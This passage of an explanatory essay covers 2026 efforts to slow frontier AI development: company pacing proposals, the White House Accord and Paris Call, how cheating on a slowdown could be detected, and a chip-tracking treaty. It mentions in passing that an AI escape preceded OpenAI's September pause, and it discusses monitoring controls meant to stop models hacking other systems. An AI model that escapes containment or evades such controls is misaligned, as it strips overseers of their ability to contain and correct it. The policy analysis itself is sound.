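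The new letter's signatories were also closer to AI development. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) notes that the earlier letter came from outside the leading companies, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the new one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous, although his chief scientist had signed.

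In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people understand the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff. Altman also hinted in an interview at an agreement between AI companies (Oreskovic, 2026).

On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed its general direction. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they didn't, people would know the talk of slowing down had been an attempt to capture regulation or influence an election.

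They have partly met the challenge. OpenAI postponed its share sale, and Altman said the delay would leave it freer to do safety work. Both companies also let outside evaluators in. But OpenAI's September pause followed an escape, and both companies released new flagship models before the end of November.

Amodei's plan shows which restraints a company will accept on its own. Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Limits on the speed of progress would come later and would require companies to coordinate, which could be legally difficult in some cases. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so companies wanting to slow down together might need the government's permission.

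He also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects in authoritarian countries, mainly China, because Chinese projects would get ahead if they slowed any more. This limit is hard to reconcile with his hope that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. The best Chinese models are only some months behind, so American companies can't gain a year this way unless their lead grows or China slows down too.

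Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes this criticism further. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, more than any American lead could provide. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The disagreement is therefore more about how long alignment will take than about whether to slow down. Using the lead carefully makes sense if two years are enough, but if alignment takes ten, only an agreement with China will help.

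OpenAI proposed its own version on 30 November, under which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The first check would be whether people can monitor a model well enough, but the company hasn't specified the threshold or what would count as passing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

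OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss some of the most important advances.

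### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train or sell frontier models should have four layers of protection:

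- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

If companies follow it, the accord could help, because it gives auditors and directors a clear job. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could make it easier to agree on a slower pace later. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of penalties and reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings secret.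 The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same pace.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, though Google and Meta have accepted the American accord. No Chinese company has signed that accord.

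Sharing warnings about incidents may be the most useful part of the Paris Call, because a fault in one company's sandbox often exists in another's. Companies can also do this without giving up any of their lead, which is probably why they agreed to it.

### How would anyone check?

An agreement to slow down works only if each side can tell whether the others are keeping it. Suppose a developer gains *G* by secretly breaking a limit. If others catch it, which happens with probability *d*, it loses that gain and incurs a penalty *L*. Cheating is worthwhile if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, which means *d* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 5, inspectors need to catch at least two thirds of cheats to deter them. A penalty of 30 would lower this to a quarter. With no penalty, cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain, and a speed limit added to an agreement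 like the White House Accord would have this weakness.

Evaluators inside a company are the most promising way to catch violations, because they can see unreleased models and ask staff about them. In November OpenAI began a trial with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its procedures cover disputes, conflicts of interest and when evaluators may publish. The details of publication matter a lot because rivals who can't see the evidence, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, have to trust the evaluator's conclusion.

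The Chinese and American governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors read their companies' research, so a treaty would have to rely on things that are harder to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the two countries in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit how many calculations developers may use to train a model, and inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and checking what people use them for. People could keep using today's safe AI.

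Inspectors would count chips because reaching the limit quickly takes many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 10²⁴ calculations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A data centre with 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about a month, but someone with 16 chips hidden in a basement would need five years. Inspectors could therefore ignore the basement and concentrate on large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

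This works only while training methods stay the same. If better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, developers would need only a twenty-seventh as many after three years. The 16 chips in the basement could then produce the same model in about ten weeks without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Such a ban would be much harder to verify, because a new training method can fit in a notebook. They think their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

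Chip tracking is therefore easiest to introduce before anyone urgently needs it. If a company or country waits for an obvious emergency, the important knowledge may already have spread.

### What would they have done without rivals?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months when it had no close competitor, and gave some testers only days in 2025, when it had several. This is what we would expect if competition undermines safety. But by 2025 OpenAI was also releasing models more often, automating more of its tests and serving far more customers. We can't observe how it would have behaved without rivals such as Anthropic and Google, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to competition.

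Developers' own explanations are more direct. Kaplan gave competition as a reason for withdrawing Anthropic's promise to pause, and more than a thousand employees signed a statement that competition discourages companies from slowing down alone. These people know their companies well, but they also have a reason to blame competition, because it excuses them from slowing down and supports their case for rules that would bind everyone. Huxiu quotes critics who, like Sacks, suspect that the leading companies want to change the rules to protect themselves. That suspicion is less convincing in the case of Anthropic's promise, because the company had no obvious reason to invent an excuse for dropping a pledge that had earned it a good reputation.

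Amodei thinks competition can also help. He encourages people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Events in autumn 2026 offer some evidence for this kind of influence. Anthropic promised on 12 September to let evaluators in, the White House Accord called for independent evaluators on 29 September, and OpenAI started its own trial in November. But these events came soon after a series of alarming incidents, while Congress was considering new laws, so OpenAI might have invited evaluators anyway.

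OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is also hard to explain with a simple version of the race claim. Its competitors were closer than ever, but it paused training twice, put its largest run on hold and accepted an expensive new monitoring system. Competition evidently doesn't prevent a developer from spending more on safety after a public failure. It may do much more to discourage precautions against dangers that haven't yet caused one.
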